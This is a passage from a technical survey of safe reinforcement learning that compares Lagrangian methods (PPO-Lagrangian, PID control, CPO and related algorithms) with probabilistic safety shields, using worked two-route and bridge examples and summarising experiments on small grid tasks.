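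2. The program updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − limit)), where η is the multiplier's learning rate and the measured cost is the average per episode.
3. Two critics, one for reward and one for cost, supply two advantages for each action, A_r and A_c.
4. PPO makes its usual clipped update, using (A_r − λA_c)/(1+λ) as the advantage.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that separate critics for reward and cost stay valid for any λ, whereas a single critic trained on reward minus λ times cost would go out of date whenever λ changed. They add that dividing by 1+λ prevents a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates.

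For an agent that picks each route half the time, the short route has A_r = +0.10. Its A_c is +0.045, because its fall rate is 10% and the average is 5.5%. With λ = 1, the combined advantage is (0.10 − 0.045)/2 = +0.0275, so PPO makes the short route more likely. With λ = 3, the combined advantage is (0.10 − 0.135)/4, or about −0.009, so PPO makes the short route less likely.

Suppose that PPO has already converged to the short route, measures fall rates exactly, and switches at once to whichever route is better under the current λ. With η = 0.5 and λ starting at 0, each update adds 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.025 to λ. The agent changes route when λ passes 2.22.

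| Update | λ | Route | Fall rate | Next change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 88 | 0 to 2.200 | Short | 10% | +0.025 |
| 89 | 2.225 | Long | 1% | −0.020 |
| 90 | 2.205 | Short | 10% | +0.025 |
| 91 | 2.230 | Long | 1% | −0.020 |
| 92 | 2.210 | Short | 10% | +0.025 |

The agent is therefore over the limit for 89 updates in a row. If each update uses 100 episodes, it falls about 890 times, twice the 445 that a 5% limit would allow.

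After that, λ goes through a cycle of nine updates, four with the short route and five with the long one. The average fall rate over the cycle is exactly 5%, and the average return is 0.789. The cycle reproduces the rotating schedule from the linear-programming theory, but spreads it over successive policies, none of which is the solution on its own. The short-route policy falls twice as often as permitted, and the long-route policy's return is 0.089 below the cycle's average. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary point in the cycle has a four in nine chance of deploying the short-route policy.

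Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove the general version. If the agent always uses a best policy for the current multiplier, its behaviour over time meets the constraints with probability 1, and its average return is within an amount proportional to η of the best possible. The theorem covers the sequence of policies, not any single one, so they keep updating the multiplier after training. Another option is to store the policies from many updates and pick one at random for each episode, but this takes a lot of storage when each policy is a large network. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't solve this, because the averaged network may not behave like a mixture of the originals.

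### Why the cost oscillates

In practice, PPO needs many updates to relearn the task under a new multiplier, and λ keeps changing in the meantime. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran this kind of gradual method on their three-place monitoring problem. The multiplier crossed the critical value after about 382,000 updates, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. By then λ had overshot, so the policy also kept its new behaviour for longer.

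Stooke and colleagues describe the plain multiplier update as integral control, an engineering term for a controller that responds to the running total of past errors. While cost is above the limit, this total keeps growing, so the pressure to reduce cost is strongest just as cost gets back to the limit and no further reduction is needed. Cost then drops well below the limit, λ gradually falls, and the agent eventually exceeds the limit again.

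Their remedy is a PID controller, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The three K's are settings. The proportional term responds immediately to an excess and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term responds to rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. Without the integral term, λ would be zero whenever cost was steady at the limit, and the agent would go back to the short route.

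With K_I = 0.5 and K_P = 20, the first batch on the short route adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 to λ. The running total then has to supply only the remaining 1.22, which takes about 49 updates instead of 89.

The proportional term also damps the swings. In the equations that Stooke and colleagues analyse, the natural damping comes from the curvature of the return and the cost. On the two routes, both are straight lines in p, so there is no natural damping. Without the proportional term, a policy that adjusted p gradually would keep swinging around 44.4%. The proportional term adds damping, so p settles at 44.4% and a single policy can end up being the solution. An agent that jumps between the two routes would keep jumping even under PID control. Stooke and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of their controller to later work, but in simulated robot tasks the proportional term removed most of the oscillation.

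### How sensitive the multiplier is to its settings

With PPO-Lagrangian, the user chooses a starting value and a learning rate for λ instead of a penalty weight. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that results are sensitive to both, because the agent earns little reward if they are too high and may break the constraint if they are too low. The 2025 paper *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also reports this sensitivity and describes it as a limit on where these methods are useful.

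Raising η to 5 in the two-route example cuts the initial delay from 89 updates to 9. But Stooke and colleagues found that a very high learning rate made λ swing between extremes, which removed the cost oscillations but lowered the final return. With a moderate integral setting and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the agent could improve at its task in every update.

The scale of the rewards also matters. Multiplying every reward in the two-route example by 10 would not change the best policy, but the critical multiplier would rise to 22.2 and the first switch would take 889 updates. To avoid this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient at every update to the same length as the reward gradient. In their tests with a simple simulated robot, learning then looked nearly identical with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

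*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why computing the best multiplier afresh for each policy works badly, although it would avoid the learning rate. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero if cost is below the limit and the highest allowed value if cost is above it. On the two routes, λ would flip between these extremes and the agent would alternate equally between them, falling in 5.5% of episodes on average, which is above the limit. The slow update does better because it retains how far each policy's cost was from the limit.

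The same paper adds a quadratic term that makes the multiplier respond smoothly to cost. By itself, this term gives a multiplier that is zero at the limit and positive only above it. With the two routes, keeping the fall rate at 5% requires a multiplier of 2.22, so with this term alone the rate would settle somewhat above 5%. The paper's full method also accounts for how much cost varies between episodes.

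*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the control approach. Its controller estimates how learning is raising or lowering cost and compensates for it. The plain and PID Lagrangian updates are special cases of this method. All the tests are in simulation.

It isn't clear how much the better controllers help. While testing *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues compared PID control with a plain multiplier and found no significant difference on their tasks, even after considerable tuning. They used TRPO for the plain version, so the result doesn't apply directly to PPO, but it gives reason to doubt that PID control fixes the problem everywhere.

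### CPO: enforcing the limit at every update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO, which builds the limit into each policy update. From the current policy π_k, it looks for a new policy π that

maximises the average of A_r under π

subject to J_c(π_k) + (average of A_c under π)/(1−γ) ≤ d

and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

KL is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. The policies within distance δ form the trust region. The middle line predicts the cost of the new policy from data that the old one collected. This prediction assumes that the agent will keep visiting the same states, so it is accurate for small policy changes but becomes unreliable for larger ones.

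The prediction is exact for the two routes because there is only one decision, so there are no later states to mispredict. Starting from an even choice between the routes, with a fall rate of 5.5%, CPO would cut the short route's probability to 44.4% in one update with δ = 0.01 and keep it there. The probability stays there because CPO calculates a new multiplier at every step to fit the limit, whereas PPO-Lagrangian carries over an old one.

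For a neural network, CPO approximates return and cost with linear functions and the distance with a quadratic. It solves this simplified problem, then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also suggest adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost as a safety margin.

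They prove that after an exact update,

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1−γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The result applies to any class of policies, including neural networks, and to every update during training. PPO-Lagrangian has nothing comparable.

But the bound is usually too loose to rely on. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a cost 140 above the limit. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, which would make learning extremely slow. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which derives similar bounds for a stricter kind of constraint, notes the same dependence on γ. It adds that its own bounds and CPO's leave out the error from estimating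 costs and advantages from samples.

Achiam and colleagues describe an alternative update that never breaks the limit if the first policy respects it, again assuming exact quantities. They don't use it, because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

The practical argument for CPO is that it reacts faster than Lagrange multiplier methods. In one simulated task with a four-legged robot, a standard multiplier method roughly respected the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350. Cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler agents within the limit but could greatly reduce their return. CPO tracked the limit much more closely in these tests, although Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods later did as well or better in Safety Gym.

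### P3O, IP3O, FOCOPS and CRPO

Later algorithms try to keep CPO's quick response without its expensive calculations, or to get rid of the multiplier.

P3O adds a term to PPO's loss that is zero while the estimated cost is within the limit and grows in proportion to the excess above it. This is the penalty on excess cost from the previous section, so the designer only has to choose a large enough weight and can keep the ordinary PPO training code. However, the penalty switches on abruptly at the limit, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions* argues that this makes training unstable there.

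Its own algorithm, IP3O, smooths the change in the penalty at the cost limit. Above the limit, the penalty is the same as in P3O. If the cost is below the limit by an amount y, the penalty becomes −α(1 − exp(−y/α)), a small bonus that levels off at α. If the bonus kept growing, it would reward the agent for avoiding the task altogether.

The paper states that any penalty weight at or above the optimal multiplier leads to a solution of the constrained problem, but this isn't quite true for the two routes. With a weight of 3 and α = 0.01, the bonus and the reward balance at a fall rate of 4.7% and a return of 0.782. The bonus acts as a safety margin and slightly lowers the return. The error bound in the paper's second theorem does include a term that grows with α.

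In each update, FOCOPS first works out the ideal new action probabilities, ignoring the limits of what the network can represent, and then trains the network to match them. This needs only ordinary gradients, while CPO also needs second-derivative information about the distance between policies. The match is approximate, so the trained policy can have a lower return or be less safe than the ideal one.

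When the measured cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, CRPO takes a step that raises the return. Otherwise it takes a step that lowers the cost, much as CPO does in recovery. CRPO has no multiplier, so the designer chooses a tolerance instead of a starting value and learning rate for λ. In the two-route example, small steps would keep the policy moving back and forth near the 44.4% mixture.

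### From exact updates to neural networks

Paternain and colleagues also ask what happens to the duality gap when a network represents the policy. Suppose that for any policy, the network can produce action probabilities that differ from it by at most ε in total in every state. The dual value is then below the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + ‖λ‖B) ε / (1−γ),

where B₀ bounds the reward per step, B bounds the costs, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter problem. With both bounds equal to 1, a multiplier of 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 3, when the highest possible return is 100. This is a much more useful bound than CPO's, though it concerns the value of the dual problem and doesn't limit the cost of any policy that the agent runs.

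The policy networks in common use are often too limited to meet the theory's assumptions. For continuous actions, a typical network outputs only the mean and sometimes the spread of a bell curve. A robot steering past a pillar may need to go left half the time and right half the time, but a bell curve that covers both sides puts most of its probability on the pillar.

Their convergence theorem also assumes that, for every multiplier, the learning algorithm finds a policy within a fixed error of the best one. Nobody has proved this for PPO with a neural network, and PPO-Lagrangian usually makes only one round of policy updates before λ changes again. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for such joint updates require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. However, slower changes also lengthen the period in which the agent breaks the limit.

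Paternain and colleagues illustrate both conditions on a gridworld with two bridges, where the agent must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single gradient step per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. When the researchers merged neighbouring cells so that the policy couldn't distinguish them, the gap widened, and with very coarse merging the agent couldn't learn the task.

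Like reward penalties, these learning methods need no safety model but depend on accurate detection of falls. If a sensor missed half the falls, the recorded fall rate on the short route would be 5%, exactly at the limit. PPO-Lagrangian would then leave λ at zero, and the agent would keep falling in 10% of episodes, even though the theorems would still hold for the recorded cost.

The limit must also be achievable, because λ rises forever if every available policy exceeds it. A strict but achievable limit can be nearly as troublesome. Suppose the designer lowers the limit to 0.5% and the agent may stay put for a return of 0. The best policy is then to take the long route half the time and stay put otherwise, which requires λ to reach 70. The long route exceeds the limit by only 0.5 percentage points, so with η = 0.5 each update adds 0.0025 to λ. The agent would take the long route, at twice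 the permitted fall rate, for about 27,000 updates before it first stayed put.

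## What theory says about shields

PPO-Lagrangian raises its penalty only after the agent has fallen too often. A shield can enforce a limit from the first episode because it calculates the risk of each action before the agent takes it. Unlike penalties and multipliers, a shield therefore needs a safety model, meaning the part of the environment's dynamics that determines the risk.

### Shields as games against the environment

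Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain how to build a shield for a hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent tries to save heating energy, and the shield keeps it within the rules. The construction has four steps:

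1. The designer writes the safety rule as an automaton, a small machine that follows events and enters an error state when the rule fails.
2. The designer writes a coarse model of the tank. It lists the water levels that could follow each level but gives no probabilities.
3. A program combines the two into a game with 602 states. In each turn, the environment picks any change in level that the model permits, and the agent picks a valve setting.
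4. The program computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to keep the game in this region.

The finished shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow could add 6 litres. A rule that checked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 96 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

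Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule in every environment that fits the model, and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove. But the construction ignores how likely harm is, so it treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as a near-certain one. In the example of the two routes, it would block both and leave the agent where it is.

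### From worst cases to probabilities

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) replaces the worst case with probabilities. The calculation starts from β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s under any policy. If s is unsafe, β(s) = 1. For every other state,

β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) β(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk of a particular action is the same sum without the minimum:

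risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) β(s′).

This is the chance of harm if the agent takes action a now and behaves as safely as possible from then on.

Value iteration solves these equations by putting a guess for β into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. Suppose that each time the agent tries to get round the awkward corner of the long route, it succeeds with probability 49.5%, falls with probability 0.5%, and otherwise stays at the corner and has to try again. Then β = 0.005 + 0.5β, which gives 1%, the fall rate of the long route. Starting from 0, value iteration produces 0.5%, 0.75%, 0.875% and so on, always below 1%.

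A shield that used one of these early values would underestimate the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses interval iteration, which also computes an estimate that starts too high and decreases. At the corner, a starting guess of 100% falls to 50.5%, then 25.75%, and reaches 1.1% after ten rounds. If the iteration stops early, a shield that uses this upper estimate is too cautious rather than too lax.

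The safety model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a Pac-Man game, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues left out the coins, but more than 100,000 states remained.

The shield also needs a rule for turning risks into decisions. Heck, Macák and colleagues explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that the 2018 rule compares each action with the safest one available. An action passes if δ × risk(s,a) ≤ β(s), where β(s) is the lowest risk available in state s and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk, so the shield blocks the short route, which is ten times as risky as the long one. With δ = 0.1, it allows both. If the agent can also stay put at no risk, every positive δ blocks both routes, because any multiple of zero is zero. But in a state where the lowest risk is 40%, δ = 0.5 allows an action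 with a risk of 80%.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed risk threshold instead. On the two routes, it works as follows.

| Risk threshold | Routes that pass | PPO learns | Return | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Neither | Depends on the fallback | – | – |
| 1% to just under 10% | Long | Long | 0.70 | 1% |
| 10% or more | Both | Short | 0.90 | 10% |

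A 5% threshold therefore forces the agent onto the long route and leaves four-fifths of the permitted risk unused. PPO does not reach the best policy at any threshold, because that policy earns 0.789 by mixing the routes and the shield evaluates each route separately.

The designer can also limit how many steps ahead the calculation covers. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code uses a limit of 15 steps and a threshold of 5%. With that limit, an action that makes a fall certain 16 steps later has a calculated risk of zero.

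### Masking, replacement and the fallback

In action masking, the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. PPO sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 100%. In action replacement, the agent chooses from all actions and the shield swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. The substitute can be the action with the lowest risk, the safe action with the highest estimated return, or a fixed action such as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its actions so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

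Masking requires a version of PPO that accepts masks. Replacement works with any learner, and can also be added to a trained policy without retraining it.

A shield with a risk threshold above zero can leave the agent with no allowed action, because an action's risk is an average over the states that might follow. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a cell where the lowest possible risk is 40%, and is otherwise harmless. Its risk is 4%, so it passes a 5% threshold. If the agent lands in that cell, every action there has a risk of at least 40%, so the shield blocks them all. This can't happen with the tank's shield if the tank starts in the winning region, because every allowed action leads to a state with another allowed action.

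When no action meets the risk threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's masking shield falls back on the actions with the lowest risk. This is sensible, but the threshold then no longer limits the risk. With a threshold of 0.5% on the two routes, both are too risky, so the fallback sends the agent along the long route at twice the permitted risk.

### What PPO learns behind a shield

As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, masking amounts to removing the unsafe actions from the environment, so PPO solves an ordinary problem with fewer actions. The program must apply the same mask to both probabilities in PPO's ratio. The agent must also receive any memory that the shield uses, such as how long ago the valve last switched. Otherwise, two situations that look the same to the agent could have different masks.

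The network gets no direct training on the actions a shield blocks. Suppose it gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the shield masks the first. The agent chooses between the other two with probabilities of 75% and 25%. If an engineer later removes the shield, the agent may choose the unsafe action most of the time.

Replacing unsafe actions can teach the agent to propose them. Suppose an agent beside the drop proposes a step towards it 60% of the time, a step away 20% of the time, and no move 20% of the time. The shield turns every step towards the drop into a step away. Stepping away earns 1 and not moving earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. Proposing a step in either direction therefore has an advantage of +0.2, and PPO reinforces both proposals. It gives three times as much total weight to the step towards the drop because that proposal is three times as common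 in the batch.

This is action aliasing, in which several proposed actions become the same executed one and the learner can't tell them apart. One remedy that Alshiekh and colleagues describe is to penalise the unsafe proposal. With a penalty of 0.5, the step towards the drop earns 0.5 and the average also becomes 0.5, so its advantage is 0 and the advantage of the step away is +0.5. PPO now favours the safe proposal, and the agent has learned this without falling. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

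Another option is to record the executed action instead of the proposed one. But PPO computes its ratio as if the old policy had chosen the recorded action. In this example, the policy assigned a probability of 20% to stepping away, but the agent stepped away 80% of the time. Pranger and Könighofer warn that replacing actions can bias the learning signal in this way.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses aliasing for continuous actions, where the shield replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the highest safe speed is 1 metre per second, proposals of 1.2 and 5 both become 1. The paper proves that all proposals with the same replacement have the same value and advantage. An agent that proposes speeds around 5 therefore gets no sign that 0.8 would be better, unless its random variation produces a proposal below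 1.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. If the shield executes 1 and the weight is 1, the penalty is 16 for a proposal of 5 and 0.04 for a proposal of 1.2, so the agent learns which way to move its proposals. The penalty also changes the agent's objective, and its weight needs tuning. The proofs assume that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning one without gaps or dents. They cover the advantage estimator that PPO commonly uses but not PPO's clipping.

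### How small risks add up

A shield with a per-action threshold can allow a very dangerous episode. For example, suppose a slippery bridge takes 100 steps to cross, with a 1% chance of a fall at each step, and the agent can step off to safety at any point. The shield calculates the risk of each step by assuming that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, so every step has a risk of 1% and passes a 1% threshold. An agent that crosses the whole bridge takes that risk 100 times, and its chance of a fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

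The rule that compares actions with the safest one has the same weakness. Heck and colleagues give a three-step example in which the safest policy has a 10% chance of harm. With δ = 0.5, the shield also allows a policy with a 27.1% chance of harm.

Ideally, a shield would keep the total risk within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already does so. Heck and colleagues prove that this is possible for a limit of zero. They also prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can do both.

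To see why, suppose that a coin toss sends the agent to a room on the left or a room on the right. Each room has a safe exit and a deadly one, and the permitted chance of death is 50%. A policy that takes the deadly exit only on the left respects the limit, and so does one that takes it only on the right, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always dies. In each episode, the shield observes only the room the agent enters. If it blocks the deadly exit on the left, it interferes with the first policy. If it allows that exit, it has to block the deadly exit on the right to stop the policy that always dies, which interferes with the second.

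A shield therefore has to assume something about the room that the agent didn't enter. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour there. It never interferes with an acceptable policy but can let the total risk exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour, so it always respects the limit but blocks more than it has to. They prove that other shields exist that respect the limit and could not safely allow any further policy. In the coin-toss example, one such shield allows the deadly exit on the left but never on the right.

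These shields check the agent's action probabilities rather than the single action it draws. The two-route example involves only one decision, so there is no other room to make assumptions about. Both the optimistic and pessimistic shields would accept any policy that takes the short route at most 44.4% of the time.

### Carrying a risk allowance from state to state

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem of the two rooms by having the agent commit in advance to where it will spend its risk. They add a number q to the state, which is the highest chance of future harm that the agent may still run. At the start, q equals the limit p. At every step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, together with an allowance for each state that might come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

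- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most q.
- The allowance for each next state is at least β, the lowest risk achievable from there.

An unsafe state has β = 1, so it needs an allowance of 1. A 1% chance of a fall therefore uses one percentage point of the allowance.

On the slippery bridge with a limit of 5%, the first step must satisfy 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × q′ ≤ 0.05, so the agent continues with an allowance q′ of at most 4.04%. The next four steps reduce it to 3.07%, 2.09%, 1.10% and 0.10%. The allowance is then too small for another step with a 1% risk, so the agent can either step off or continue with a probability of about one in ten. Its total chance of a fall is at most 5%, compared with 63% under the per-action threshold.

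In the two-route example, always taking the short route would exceed the 5% allowance, but a mixture that takes it 44.4% of the time uses exactly the full allowance. With a fixed penalty, this mixture could only tie with other policies. Here it counts as a single action, and its return of 0.789 beats the long route's 0.70.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in the shielded environment has at most a probability p of ever reaching an unsafe state, if it bases its choices on the current state and allowance. The proof is by induction. From a safe state, the chance of harm within zero steps is 0, so it can't exceed the allowance. If the chance of harm within n steps never exceeds the allowance in any state, then the chance within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next allowances. By the first condition, that average is at most the current allowance, q.

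The proof doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so the limit holds for an untrained agent too. But the limit applies to each episode separately, so with a limit of 5%, a training run of 1,000 episodes could include 50 falls on average.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, the best policy in the shielded environment is the best of all policies that respect the limit, so the shield does not reduce the best achievable return. If β is only an upper bound, the best return under the shield approaches this optimum as the bound tightens, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. Neither theorem guarantees that PPO will find the best policy. The agent has to learn to divide up its allowance as well as do the task, and they acknowledge that this larger problem may slow learning.

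### Giving each step its own budget

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the chance of harm. Each step t has a risk budget εₜ, and the budgets add up to at most the total limit ε. The shield executes the task policy's action only if taking it and then following the backup policy would keep the chance of harm below εₜ. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

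If an episode has at most T steps, each step can have a budget of ε/T. For episodes without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest budgets of 6ε/(π²(t+1)²), where t starts at 0 and π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. If the total budget ε is 5%, the first step gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%.

These budgets can be much stricter than a carried allowance. Dividing 5% equally over the 100 steps of the bridge leaves 0.05% per step, so the shield blocks every 1% step, while the carried allowance permits five. In the two-route example, no division of a 5% total permits the short route's 10% risk, so the agent still earns 0.70. Goodall and Belardinelli recognise that equal budgets are usually too cautious. They describe a running budget that subtracts only the immediate risk of each step and then adjusts for the agent's survival, which is the same arithmetic as on the bridge.

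The paper's main safety theorem states that the total chance of harm is at most ε if the backup policy's chance of harm from the start is below ε and the step budgets add up to at most ε. But the proof leaves out the risk that the agent runs while the backup policy is in control, so the total chance of harm can exceed ε even when both conditions hold.

Suppose the limit is 5%, with budgets of 2% for the first step and 3% for the second. Every action at the first step has a 4% chance of a fall, and the backup policy has no risk after that. The first step exceeds its budget, so the backup policy acts, but it can't avoid the risk either. At the second step, the task policy proposes an action with a 2% risk, which is within budget, so the shield allows it. Both conditions hold, yet the total chance of a fall is 1 − 0.96 × 0.98, or 5.9%.

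The theorem becomes correct if the backup policy's starting risk and all the step budgets add up to at most ε. In this example, the budgets could then total at most 1%. If the backup policy starts with no risk, the original condition is sufficient.

The method can also estimate the safety model from experience. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this version has a guarantee that holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The number of tries grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps within which danger must show up and ε′ is smaller than the step budget. With H = 10, ε′ just under 0.05% and an 8 × 8 grid, this is about 26 billion tries of each action in each state, before a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. The theorem is therefore of little practical use at such small budgets, and it doesn't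 cover accidents while the agent is collecting the data.

### Reweighting actions with logic rules

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) takes a different approach, in which the shield reduces the probability of dangerous actions instead of blocking them. The new probability of an action is proportional to

π(a|s) × P(safe|s,a),

where π(a|s) is the policy's own probability and P(safe|s,a) is the probability that the action is safe. The second factor comes from logic rules combined with noisy sensor readings.

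For example, suppose a rule defines moving towards a drop as unsafe. The agent moves north with probability 60%, east with 20% and south with 20%, and a sensor reports an 80% chance of a drop to the north. Multiplying each probability by the chance that the move is safe gives weights of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for north and 0.2 each for east and south. Rescaled to sum to one, the new probabilities are about 23%, 38% and 38%. The chance of stepping over the drop falls from 48% to 18%.

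The designer needs only rules about what makes the next step dangerous, not a transition model. The reweighting is also differentiable, so PPO can calculate how a change in the network would affect the final action probabilities. The 2023 paper states that training converges under these shields and contrasts this with shields that reject actions outright.

Reweighting doesn't enforce a risk limit by itself. If the rules correctly rate the short route as 90% safe and the long one as 99% safe, an agent that used to choose them equally often would take the short route 47.6% of the time after reweighting. Its chance of a fall would drop only from 5.5% to 5.3%. PPO could also cancel the effect by raising the network's own probability for the short route, unless the training objective includes a separate term for safety. Rules that cover only the next step can also take effect too late. A car heading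 for a cliff must brake well before the edge, so the rules would have to account for its stopping distance.

### What the theorems assume

The guarantees differ in how much they require the designer to know.

| Shield | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | The agent never breaks the rule | The model includes everything the environment can do; the start is in the winning region |
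| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Chance of harm at most p in each episode | Finite environment; correct probabilities for everything that affects safety; β never too low; starting value of β at most p |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, known model | Chance of harm at most ε, with the correction above | Correct transition probabilities; backup policy's starting risk plus all step budgets at most ε |
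| Goodall and Belardinelli, estimated model | The same, with high probability | Enough tries of every action in every state; danger shows up within H steps |

The worst-case shield needs only a list of possible events, so a designer who is unsure can add events to it and accept a more cautious shield. The list must still include every event that can happen. Alshiekh and colleagues count any event outside the model as a win for the agent, so their shield allows every action once the tank does something the model rules out.

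Probabilistic shields also depend on accurate probabilities. If each attempt at the awkward corner had a 3% chance of a fall instead of the 0.5% the shield assumes, the long route would lead to a fall 6% of the time. The shield would still calculate a 1% risk and, with a 5% threshold, let the agent take that route.

The safety rule must also be correct, since every calculation starts from a list of unsafe states. If the list includes the drop but leaves out a staircase, β is too low near the stairs because the shield doesn't count a fall there as unsafe.

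The shield must also identify the current state correctly. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a function that converts each observation into a state of the safety model. If that function is off by one cell in a grid environment, the shield looks up the risks of the wrong cell. The software generates the safety model automatically for their own grid environments, so the model matches the environment by construction. On a robot, the designer has to build the model and estimate the state from sensors.

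The starting state matters because a shield can only choose among the agent's available actions. If even the safest policy has an 8% chance of harm from that state, no shield can meet a 5% limit.

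## Small-grid experiments in which the shield knows the hazards

On a small grid, a designer can meet the conditions of the shield theorems exactly. The program that runs the grid already contains every slip probability and hazard position, so the designer only has to copy them into the safety model. Shielded agents then have far fewer accidents than agents trained with PPO alone, as expected, because the shield starts with knowledge that the other agents have to learn. The experiments are more informative about how well PPO learns behind a shield and how different shields compare.

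### Six tasks for the allowance shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO with their shield, which carries a risk allowance from state to state. They compared it with unconstrained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, and ran each method ten times. The safety bound in the table is the highest permitted chance of entering an unsafe state during an episode.

| Task | States | Longest episode | Training steps | Safety bound |
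|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 25,000 | 0.1% |
| Colour bombs, 9 × 9 | 81 | 100 | 25,000 | 5% |
| Colour bombs, 15 × 15 | 900 | 250 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 600 | 200,000 | 1% |
| Pacman, without the coins | About 100,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1% |

In the colour-bomb grids, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a coloured zone and must avoid the bombs. One move in ten goes in a random wrong direction. In the bridge environments, lava lies between the start and a goal with a reward of 1, and 4% of moves don't go as intended. The Pacman agent earns a reward of 1 for each coin and must avoid a ghost.

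In the media streaming task, which does not use a grid, the agent manages a buffer that holds up to 20 packets. At each step, a packet leaves the buffer with probability 70%. A "fast" action adds a packet with probability 90%, and a "slow" action adds one with probability 10%. The agent receives a reward of -1 whenever the buffer is empty, and the safety rule allows at most 20 fast actions per episode.

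Shielded PPO stayed within the safety bound throughout training in every task. Its return reached 1, or almost 1, in both colour-bomb grids and on both bridges. In media streaming, its return improved but stayed below zero. Shielded PPO learned slightly more slowly than unconstrained PPO in most tasks and much more slowly on the bridges. An agent that ignores safety does best there by going straight up, and unconstrained PPO learned this almost immediately. The shielded agent had to find the bridge or, in the second version, a way around the lava, but it still needed no more than 100,000 steps.

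The shield's theorem guarantees the safety bound but not a good policy, so the returns are the more valuable result. However, the colour-bomb and bridge tasks barely test the trade-off between risk and return, because a cautious agent can still earn the full reward of 1 and loses only time. Media streaming does have a trade-off, but the agent can always obey the rule by counting its fast actions and switching to slow ones, so it never has to risk a violation.

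### Why the constrained methods did badly

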